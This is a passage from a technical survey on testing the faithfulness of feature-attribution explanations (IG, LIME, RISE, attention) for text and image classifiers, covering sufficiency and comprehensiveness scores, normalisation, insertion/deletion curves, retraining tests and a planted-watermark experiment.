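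| e-SNLI | 16 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention tended to agree better with the human rationales. On Movies, it scored 0.417 for agreement and LIME scored 0.280, where 1 would mean that every token in the human rationale ranked above every other token. Their sufficiency scores, however, were almost equal. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.525 for agreement and LIME only 0.073, but LIME had a much better sufficiency score.

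### Random highlighting as the reference point

Sufficiency scores, where lower is better, need to be compared with the scores for random tokens. On BoolQ, attention's top tokens preserved nearly all of the model's confidence, with a score of 0.022, but random tokens did slightly better, at 0.005. LIME's score on e-SNLI was much higher, at 0.389, but still better than the 0.487 for random tokens, so its ranking did identify tokens that mattered more than most.

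If masking hardly changes a model's output, every ranking will get a low score and appear sufficient. This happened with harmless Wikipedia comments, where even empty selections scored low. It can also happen when a text contains so much evidence that almost any sample of it is enough, or when the model makes little use of the text. The latter is a likely explanation for BoolQ, where the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, was only 0.471 on yes/no questions.

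Comparison with random rankings distinguishes these cases from a useful ranking, provided that the random sets are the same size and the test masks the remaining tokens in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings to reduce the effect of chance. LIME beat random highlighting on all seven datasets, by 0.08 to 0.24. The gradient beat it on four, and attention on three, with a tie on FEVER. LIME's good results therefore don't come only from models that keep their prediction with almost any selection of tokens.

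### Better scores from the same explanations

A film review with nine tenths of its words missing looks very different from an ordinary review. A model can therefore respond differently to the test's fragments than to full reviews, and the scores will then reflect behaviour that users don't encounter. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* with BERT classifiers that recognised masked texts and gave predictions for them that improved the scores. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

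On ordinary texts, the modified classifiers kept the original predictions. Hsia and colleagues say the explanations typically stayed the same too, although this is less obvious for LIME because it runs the model on masked copies of the text. The explanations always highlighted the top 10 percent of tokens. The table shows the scores before and after the change, with the sign of the sufficiency scores changed to match the table above.

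| Dataset | Highlighting | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | IG | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ | IG | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| BoolQ | LIME | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Movies and BoolQ (doubtful) | Random | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
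| MultiRC | Random | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The random results for Movies and BoolQ are doubtful because the paper's main table gives identical figures for both datasets. The appendix repeats the identical inflated scores, even though the modified classifiers recognised masked texts with different accuracy (85.0 percent on Movies and 92.2 percent on BoolQ). One set of figures is probably a copying error. If the original sufficiency score of 0.06 belongs to Movies, random tokens were more sufficient than IG's top tokens on that dataset. If it belongs to BoolQ, random tokens were the least sufficient of all on BoolQ.

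The MultiRC results have no such duplicates. Random highlighting on the modified classifier reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75, compared with 0.31 for LIME on the original, even though random highlights are not a better explanation. The classifier's F1 score on MultiRC did change slightly for some methods, from 71.4 to 70.3 at worst, because the classifier sometimes mistook an ordinary text for a masked one.

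Comprehensiveness rose much more than sufficiency improved, especially on Movies. Subtracting one score from the other shows what the two measure together:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = f(x_S) - f(x_{\setminus S}).$$

The confidence on the full text cancels out, leaving the difference between the model's confidence on the highlighted tokens and its confidence on all the others. This difference can't exceed 1. Averaged over the highlighting methods, it rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on Movies.

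Before the change, the Movies classifier had an average confidence of 85.8 percent on the highlighted tokens alone and 77.7 percent on the rest of the text. The second figure could fall much further than the first could rise. These averages are only a rough guide, since they differ by 8.1 points while the scores imply a difference of about 14.

The two averages also matter for ordinary explanations. In a review of 774 tokens, an explanation would highlight about 77, and the other 697 would usually have led the classifier to the same answer with only slightly less confidence. A reader who sees the highlighted tokens might still conclude that the classifier relied on them. They are sufficient, but so is the remaining text, much as features 1 and 2 could replace each other in the four-feature model.

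The result is an objection to a leaderboard on which developers can submit their own models. It doesn't imply that ordinary classifiers have inflated scores, and it isn't a direct objection to comparing LIME and IG on one unmodified model. Hsia and colleagues argue that trying hard to improve a score isn't cheating, since that is what benchmarks are for, and that with a good benchmark such efforts would produce better explanations. Training on masked copies, as Hase and colleagues recommend, wouldn't stop developers from inflating scores, because a model can still tell masked texts from ordinary ones.

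### Scaling the scores to the model's range

Even without deliberate inflation, the same score can be good for one model and bad for another. Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing the loss of confidence by the loss on an empty text, as in the formula given with the beer-review experiments. In the film review from the start, "superb" alone gave a confidence of 0.82 against 0.90 for the whole text. If an empty review gets 0.50, the normalised sufficiency is

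$$1 - \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.80,$$

so "superb" preserves 80 percent of what the text adds. If an empty review gets 0.80, the result is only 0.20, although the uncorrected score is 0.08 in both cases.

Dividing comprehensiveness by the same quantity changed some of Carton and colleagues' conclusions about human rationales. On FEVER, removing the rationale had seemed to hurt the prediction more when the text refuted a claim than when it supported one. After normalisation, the two classes scored about the same, which suggests that the difference came from the model's default answer. Similar differences between classes remained on Movies and MultiRC.

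*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses the same correction with a text of zeros as the empty input. But an empty input doesn't always give the lowest confidence. For example, keeping only "slow" could make the classifier less confident in "positive" than keeping nothing. Carton and colleagues therefore clip the normalised scores to between 0 and 1.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, look for the model's actual limits on each input. AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", is the average loss of confidence as a test removes features one at a time. For sufficiency, the test starts with the lowest-ranked feature. If $A$ is the resulting score, and $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores that any order of the features could produce, then

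$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}.$$

Sufficiency scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Two toy models from Edin and colleagues show that perfect explanations can score above 0, and that their scores can differ between models. Each model adds up four weighted yes/no features and outputs 1 when all four are present. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the even model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the concentrated model. These weights are the correct attributions, but ranking the features by them gives a sufficiency score of 0.50 for the even model and 0.35 for the concentrated one.

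An imperfect ranking can also get the same uncorrected score on both models:

| Model | Ranking, highest first | Score | Possible range | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.525 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.10 |
| Concentrated | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.525 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.32 |

For the even model, the ranking only swaps the two least important features. For the concentrated model, it places a feature with weight 0.1 above one with weight 0.7, which is a much more serious mistake. The two errors get the same uncorrected score but different normalised scores.

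Interactions between features also change the range of possible sufficiency scores. When Edin and colleagues combined pairs of features with OR, the best (lowest) possible score was 0.325. With AND and the same weights, it was 0.65, so even the best explanation of the AND model would score worse than a mediocre explanation of the OR model.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. When the search kept five orders, a 100-token text took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten. For articles from the AG News dataset, the search had to keep 1,000 orders before the limits stabilized.

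**What normalisation changes.** Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods, including IG, LIME and occlusion. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. For sufficiency, the results were:

| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.47 | 0.97 |
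| SST-2 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Except on SNLI, normalisation changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations far more than it changed which methods did best. It can't change the order of the methods on any single text, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. The small changes in their overall order come from averaging across texts, since a text with a narrow range counts for more after normalisation.

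Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare uncorrected scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. Their objection to such comparisons affects the finding that standard models had inflated sufficiency scores compared with mask-trained ones. It hardly affects LIME's lead over IG, because both methods explained the same models. The comparison across models is still useful, but it doesn't show that explanations of the mask-trained models are less faithful.

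Studies still use the uncorrected scores. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used IG to explain a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (a focus on pursuing goals). They chose IG over three alternatives partly because of its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Because they compared the methods on one model, the missing normalisation probably matters little for their choice. They also used the two scores to compare baselines for IG, and Covert and Lee's warning about matching the test's masking applies to that comparison.

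### Masking in proportion to the scores

A sufficiency test that keeps two tokens treats them alike, even if one has a score of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose masking every token partially instead. If token $i$ has the embedding $x_i$ and an attribution score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the softened embedding is

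$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(a_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of random zeros and ones, and each number in the embedding is kept with probability $a_i$. In an embedding of 100 numbers, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90 and a token with a score of 0.3 keeps about 30. The test runs the model on the softened text and applies Carton and colleagues' normalisation. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.74 on the softened text and 0.50 on a text of zeros. The soft sufficiency is 1 − 0.16/0.40 = 0.60. For soft comprehensiveness, each number is kept with probability $1 - a_i$.

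Zhao and Aletras judged the tests by how often they preferred a method's attribution to random scores for the same text. The averages over four datasets and five methods were:

| Test | Whole tokens masked | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |

Soft masking did better, but the soft sufficiency test still ranked the real attribution higher in less than half of cases, where a coin toss would score 0.5. Ties may explain some of this, because they count as failures. The normalised scores ignore any rise in confidence, so two explanations that both preserve the prediction can tie. On AG News, soft masking did worse, and the sufficiency result fell from 0.385 to 0.294.

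The comparison assumes that every method's attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is one of the things a faithfulness test should check.

The methods can be ranked by how often they beat random scores. Soft masking changed this ranking considerably for comprehensiveness, moving DeepLIFT from fourth of five to first and IG from first to fourth. The sufficiency ranking barely changed. The top two methods, both versions of attention, swapped places, and IG stayed third.

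Zhao and Aletras see it as an advantage that soft masking doesn't require choosing $k$, but its result depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. Under the formula, an attribution that gave every token a score of 1 would mask nothing and get a perfect soft sufficiency score without identifying which tokens mattered. Partially erased embeddings also don't correspond to real text, so the softened inputs may be as unlike the model's training data as masked ones.

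### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the answer

In some systems, a selector picks a few features as the explanation, and a predictor receives only those. DeYoung and colleagues considered such systems inherently faithful because we know exactly which text the predictor received, so they didn't report sufficiency scores for them.

But the selector sees the whole input and can pass on the answer through its choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a system of this kind, L2X, to classify handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it was right 96 percent of the time. One pixel can't show a digit's shape, but its position can encode the digit that the selector has already recognised, so the pixel can be sufficient for the predictor even though it is useless as an explanation.

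To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator to predict the correct labels from inputs with a random half of the features masked. The evaluator never learns the selector's code, so its predictions have to rely on how the selected features normally relate to the label. If the evaluator is much less accurate than the original system, the selector was probably encoding the answers in its choice of features.

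Hsia and colleagues showed that explanations can encode the prediction and still pass EVAL-X. They used a film-review classifier that was 92.5 percent accurate, and counted the encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was at least 10 percent lower. Their explanations were words in the review that were typical of the predicted label, chosen without looking at how the classifier had reached its prediction. With one word per review, the evaluator's accuracy was only 61.5 percent, so EVAL-X detected the encoding. With ten words it was 83.7 percent, within the permitted drop, and with 100 words it was 92.4 percent. Someone with direct access to the evaluator could pass with a single word.

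Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X fails at its intended purpose. That is fair for explanations of ten words or more, but EVAL-X did catch the very short ones, which are closest to the single-pixel case. The words that passed also differ from a meaningless pixel, because a word like "superb" is evidence of a positive review. EVAL-X can confirm that such words predict the label, but it can't determine whether the classifier being explained used them, because it never runs that classifier.

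## Image classifiers: adding pixels back, and retraining on what is kept

Tests on image classifiers usually score a pixel ranking at each step as the kept set grows from an empty canvas to the full picture. In these tests, integrated gradients (IG) tends to be good at choosing pixels to remove but poor at choosing pixels to keep. RISE, a perturbation method that averages over thousands of random masks, is usually best at choosing which to keep. But the order of the methods varies by classifier, and retraining can change it again. Some classifiers also still make high-confidence predictions from a few pixels that look meaningless to people.

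### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two tests that most later image studies use. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in ranked order, a few at a time. Its score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the predicted class as pixels are restored, and higher is better. The deletion test starts from the full image and blackens pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes confidence drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under its curve is better.

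Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "heron" with a confidence of 0.90. One ranking starts with a compact patch around the head and neck. Another starts with isolated pixels scattered over the whole bird. With invented figures, five steps might look like this:

| Pixels restored or removed | Insertion, compact | Insertion, scattered | Deletion, compact | Deletion, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
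| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Area under the curve | 0.675 | 0.405 | 0.300 | 0.134 |

The area is calculated under straight lines joining the points. For the first column it is 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.40 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.675, where 0.475 is the average of the first and last values. The compact ranking scores better on insertion, and the scattered one on deletion.

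The insertion score equals the full confidence minus the average sufficiency score over all sizes. For the compact ranking, that average sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.675 = 0.225. Likewise, the deletion score equals the full confidence minus the average comprehensiveness. Averaging over all sizes gives sets that cover most of the picture as much weight as small ones, so the curve is more informative than its area if the aim is a short explanation. To reach a confidence of 0.70, the compact ranking needs 40 percent of the pixels and the scattered one needs 80 percent.

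The insertion score also depends on the canvas to which pixels are restored. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch of pixels on a plain grey canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. A blurred canvas has no sharp edges around the restored region, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. Petsiuk and colleagues didn't use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

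### RISE and optimised masks

RISE works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask $M$ with values between 0 (black) and 1 (fully visible).
3. Multiply the image by the mask and run the model.
4. Repeat this $N$ times and average the masks, weighting each one by the model's confidence.

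The score of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot M^{(n)}\big)\,M^{(n)}_i.$$

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They avoided masking pixels independently because small changes scattered over an image can sharply shift a classifier's confidence, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample well.

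If the masks contain only zeros and ones, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes. On the four-feature model this gives (0.70, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65), the same order as simplified LIME at $p = 0.5$. The two methods always rank features identically when each feature is present independently with probability $p$, because the average output with feature $i$ present then equals the overall average plus $(1 - p)$ times that feature's weight in simplified LIME. In practice they differ because LIME gives one score to each superpixel and gives more weight to lightly masked copies, while RISE uses soft, overlapping blobs and weights all masks equally.

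**Optimised masks.** In 2017 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi replaced random sampling with a search for one good mask. In the version that preserves the prediction, gradient steps adjust the mask to maximise

$$f(x \text{ masked by } m) - \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where each $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a feature. On the four-feature model, the best mask keeps features 1, 3 and 4 if $\lambda$ is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6 it keeps feature 1 or feature 2 alone, and above 0.6 it keeps nothing.

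The answer thus depends on the penalty on mask size, which nobody knows how to set. In 2019, Fong and colleagues eliminated the penalty by fixing the share of the image to keep and searching for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest output. Repeating the search for several sizes gives the smallest share that reaches a chosen confidence. This is the image counterpart of counting how many words of a review are enough for a confident prediction.

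Like backward selection, these searches optimise nearly the same quantity that a sufficiency test measures, so a good score on the test is partly a result of the optimisation. Unlike RISE, they also need the model's gradients. Without the smoothness requirement, a search over single pixels could exploit the model's sensitivity to small scattered changes, which Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid.

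### IG, LIME and RISE on the same classifiers

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) includes all three methods in a comparison on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Both tests used a black canvas.

| Classifier | Deletion: IG | LIME | RISE | Insertion: IG | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.138 | 0.186 | 0.114 | 0.386 | 0.472 | 0.554 |
| VGG16 | 0.114 | 0.258 | 0.106 | 0.276 | 0.273 | 0.485 |
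| EfficientNet | 0.078 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.248 | 0.223 | 0.439 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.096 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.258 | 0.384 | 0.443 |

RISE has the best insertion score on all four classifiers, by a wide margin over IG. LIME's insertion score is clearly better than IG's on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, about the same on VGG16 and slightly worse on EfficientNet. On deletion, IG beats LIME on all four classifiers and RISE on two. LIME's consistent lead over IG on the BERT classifiers therefore doesn't extend to images. IG took about one second per image, LIME 6.5 seconds and RISE 8.4.

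LIME's results vary a lot between studies. On ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured 0.122 for deletion and 0.694 for insertion, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE. They used 1,000 samples for LIME and 8,000 for RISE, so the difference in sample count may explain part of this small gap. The higher insertion scores for both methods partly reflect the blurred canvas, so one can't compare insertion scores across papers.

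*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME and RISE, but not IG, on two face datasets and one bird dataset. RISE did better on both the deletion and insertion tests on all three. On the face dataset VGGFace2, LIME scored 0.203 for deletion and 0.619 for insertion, while RISE scored 0.138 and 0.653.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), removing random pixels gave a deletion score of 0.235 on a version of ResNet50, while IG scored 0.123 and occlusion scored 0.350. Occlusion was worse than random on all four classifiers in the study, which is strange because it ranks regions by the damage that removing them does. Petsiuk and colleagues had measured 0.142 for sliding-window occlusion on ResNet50. Either the size and spacing of the window affect the score enormously or one of the implementations has a fault,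 so a single published figure for "occlusion" is weak evidence about the method.

Chen and colleagues also developed a greedy search that adds image regions one at a time, each time picking the region that most improves the sum of four scores. The first rewards kept regions that the network represents much like its target, and the second rewards regions whose removal destroys this resemblance, so the method selects for both sufficiency and necessity. The third favours inputs on which the model is certain, and the fourth penalises redundant regions. Reordering LIME's regions this way improved its VGGFace2 scores to 0.165 and 0.631.

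Hiding part of an image can also correct a mistake. On 400 misclassified bird photographs, confidence in the right species peaked at an average of 0.25 when regions were added in the order given by an earlier method, and 0.45 when the order came from the greedy search. Confidence along an insertion curve can therefore rise well above its value on the full image, as it did for the film review without "slow".

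Chen and colleagues claim that their greedy search always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total. The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a set than to a smaller set inside it. Complementary features, such as 3 and 4 in the four-feature model, violate this condition. *Less is More* (2025), a follow-up with the same short title, drops the claim and describes its search as a practical heuristic.

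The follow-up also tested newer models that link images with text and other media:

| Model | Deletion: IG | RISE | Insertion: IG | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.356 | 0.535 |
| ImageBind | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.558 | 0.470 |
| LanguageBind | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.273 | 0.475 |

CLIP and LanguageBind show the familiar pattern, but on ImageBind IG scores best on both tests. RISE had only 500 masks here, which may have hurt its results. The study also included iGOS++, a later optimised-mask method. On CLIP, it ran the model more than 16,000 times per image and took 85 seconds, compared with two seconds for RISE, but still scored worse than RISE on both tests (0.293 and 0.447). Optimising a mask evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking at every size.

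### Why scattered pixels do well on one test and badly on the other

IG scores every pixel separately, and its top pixels are often scattered. Blackening them puts small, sharp marks all over an object and disturbs the edges and textures that a network responds to. The classifier's confidence can fall quickly even though a person would still recognise the heron. On an empty canvas, the same pixels are isolated dots that don't form a shape, so the confidence stays low until most of the picture is back. A compact patch has the opposite effect, because adding it shows a recognisable part of the bird, while removing it leaves the rest visible.

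*Making Sense of Dependence* gives a similar explanation and some evidence for it. Its method scores the cells of a grid, so a finer grid produces a sharper map. On MobileNetV2, changing the grid from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The method and the classifier were the same in both cases, so the coarseness of the map affected the scores.

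The same paper prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts with inputs close to the real image, while insertion starts with a canvas far from it. Deletion is a reasonable way to find which pixels the prediction needs, but it doesn't test sufficiency, which concerns what the model does when it is given only the top pixels. IG's good deletion scores are therefore no evidence that its top pixels are sufficient. On most of these classifiers, its insertion scores suggest that they are not, at least on a black canvas.

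*Local Path Integration for Attribution* combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs. For the heron, the compact ranking gets 0.375 and the scattered one 0.271. If both tests use the same canvas, this difference is the quantity that Hsia and colleagues inflated for text, so it can be manipulated in the same way.

### Removing pixels and retraining

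To keep unfamiliar masked images from distorting the results, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained the classifier on them. Their test, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, say 30 percent, with a constant value in all of the images.
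3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels contained information that the network can't recover from the rest. Keep-and-retrain instead keeps the top-ranked share of pixels, replaces the others, and counts high accuracy as a success, so it tests sufficiency with a retrained network.

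Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods, including IG, did no better than a random ranking at finding pixels whose removal lowers accuracy. Two other papers report that IG does badly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in IG's order didn't lower accuracy until 70 percent of them were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) remarks that IG satisfies axioms such as completeness but does poorly at highlighting the features that contribute most.

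This contrasts with the deletion test, where IG scored 0.123 and random removal 0.235. The scatter of IG's pixels may explain the difference. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so removing isolated ones destroys little information. The original network wasn't trained on such speckled images and fails on them, while a new network trained on them learns to classify from the remaining pixels. If so, IG's deletion score partly measures how badly a network handles speckles it wasn't trained on.

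Random rankings are also hard to beat in keep-and-retrain. A random tenth of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 5,000 pixels spread evenly over the scene, as many as in a 71 by 71 thumbnail, and a new network can learn a great deal from them. A method that keeps the 5,000 pixels on a heron's head shows the head in full detail but nothing else.

**Objections to retraining.** Retraining produces a different network from the one that made the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the test therefore measures whether a method finds the key features of a dataset more than whether it explains any particular model. If the original network relies entirely on feature 1, and feature 2 always carries the same information, a network retrained without feature 1 will use feature 2 instead and lose no accuracy. A correct explanation of the original network would then get the worst possible result. Hooker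 and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all of the redundant features are removed.

The test can also leak the class through the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this shape strongly affects the results, whatever values the removed pixels had. If a method removes exactly the heron, the hole has the heron's outline, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the class from it. Accuracy may therefore fall less when a method outlines the object more precisely. Keep-and-retrain has the same weakness, since the positions of the kept pixels can encode the class, as those of the single pixels chosen by L2X did.

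Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 comparison, the 2019 version of optimised masks did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the paper's method did about as well once its maps were blurred. Blurring adds no information about the model, so at least part of the difference came from the smoothness of the maps.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The 2019 CIFAR-10 study trained 120 networks to compare eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, and didn't attempt ImageNet. Rong and colleagues propose keeping the original network and filling each removed pixel with a noisy estimate from its neighbours, which makes the removal harder to detect. They report more consistent rankings and up to 99 percent less computation.

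### Confidence on pixels that look meaningless

Carter and colleagues applied sufficient input subsets, the method used to find small sets of words in the beer-review experiment, to image classifiers. Many of the resulting sets of pixels were unrecognizable. Their study uses the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features. On CIFAR-10, networks remained confident with 95 percent of the image masked, although people couldn't make out the object in the remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024. On ImageNet, pixels near the border of a photograph were often sufficient for a confident prediction.

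To check whether masked images simply provoke erratic behaviour, as Hase and colleagues argued for text, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the small subsets alone. This was in effect a keep-and-retrain test, and the new networks also reached high accuracy on test images. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the benchmark. For example, a photograph's border may show water or sky, which often goes with particular classes. The test is not conclusive, because a network that had seen the full image chose the pixels, and their positions may have given some information about the class.

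These subsets fully pass a sufficiency test because they are small and preserve the prediction. They show that the classifier would give the same answer from almost none of the image, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on it. Carter and colleagues give the example of a cancer detector that needs only the pixels of a ruler in the picture. But the object itself may also have been sufficient, just as feature 2 was sufficient as well as feature 1.

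The result also complicates the case for smooth masks. RISE and the optimised masks of 2019 can only highlight broad regions, so they could not show that a classifier depends on 51 scattered pixels. This restriction is part of why their maps look sensible. Carter and colleagues avoid such restrictions because they want to report the features a model uses, even when those differ from what people expect. However, an unrestricted search may also pick up artefacts of the masking. Both kinds of subset can score well on sufficiency, so the score can't show which approach is better.

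Averaging several networks, or randomly dropping input pixels during training, can reduce the problem somewhat. Both led to sufficient subsets with more recognisable content. The size of the subset also often differed between correctly and incorrectly classified images.

### How far the tests agree

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared many image metrics and concluded that they seem to measure different underlying properties. Results on one dataset didn't necessarily hold on another, and methods with attractive theoretical properties didn't necessarily beat ones that need less computation. They recommend testing methods again for each use instead of looking for one that is best for every use.

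Ranking the twelve entries in *Making Sense of Dependence* by deletion score and then by insertion score gives a rank correlation of 0.33 on ResNet50, −0.11 on MobileNetV2, −0.23 on EfficientNet and above 0.5 on VGG16, where 1 would mean identical order. With only twelve entries these correlations are imprecise, but a method's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on the other. A third test in the paper measures how well the scores of random sets of pixels predict the drop in confidence when those pixels are removed. On ResNet50 it gave IG 0.162 and RISE 0.182, each with an uncertainty of about 0.03, so it couldn't separate two methods that are far apart on insertion.

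*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a metric that compares both the size and the order of the attribution scores with the model's response. The paper reports that this metric is twice as consistent as existing ones and depends less on the baseline.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, change the filling instead. They object that black pixels still carry information, so if a classifier distinguishes black cats from white ones, blackening part of a black cat may strengthen the evidence for its class. Their test, FUD, keeps the chosen pixels fixed and fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images from noise step by step. A realistic filling around a cat's head would normally be the rest of the cat, which would add new evidence for the class. After roughly the first 5 percent of the steps, FUD therefore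 uses the classifier's gradient to steer the filling away from the predicted class.

Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's judgements differ significantly from those of earlier tests and are more reliable. FUD leaves the original classifier untouched, which avoids the main objection to retraining. But its two aims conflict, since a cat's head with no trace of a cat around it is not a typical photograph. FUD is also stricter than a test with randomly drawn fillings, because it chooses fillings that work against the prediction. A set of pixels that fails under FUD may still be sufficient for most realistic ways of completing the picture.

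## What other tests show about gradient and surrogate scores

In a masking test, the tester doesn't know which pixels or words a network relied on and can only check what happens when some of them are masked. In other tests, the tester knows part of this in advance, having planted a feature in the training data or chosen a model whose weights are easy to read. These tests have found faults in integrated gradients (IG) and LIME that a good sufficiency score can hide.

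### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks on three versions of the same photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so it was evidence for "dog". In the second, half of each carried it, so it was evidence for neither. The third had no watermarks.

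The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network rated a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The first group scored 0.92 on photographs like those in training, but 0.79 when cats and dogs carried the watermark equally often. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 in both cases.

The researchers then applied IG and four related methods to every test photograph, with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average absolute score over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means the watermark received no extra importance. The table averages the results for cats and dogs.

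| Source of the map | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|
| IG, watermark predicted "dog" in training | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| IG, watermark uninformative in training | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| IG, no watermark in training | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Edge-detection filter, no network | 1.7 | 1.1 |

IG highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to treat it as evidence. The presence of the watermark explained 64 percent of the variation in IG's results, while the difference in training between the first two groups of networks explained only 2 percent. An edge-detecting filter that uses no network gave the watermark about as much importance as IG did.

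A second experiment varied the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles, with similar results. IG gave lightness values more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

The planted answer showed that IG highlights the watermark even when the network does not rely on it, which masking on a single network could not have revealed. Suppose a tester has only a network that learned the shortcut. IG highlights the watermark, removing the watermark changes some predictions, and the tester correctly concludes that the network relies on it. But the tester does not learn that IG would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

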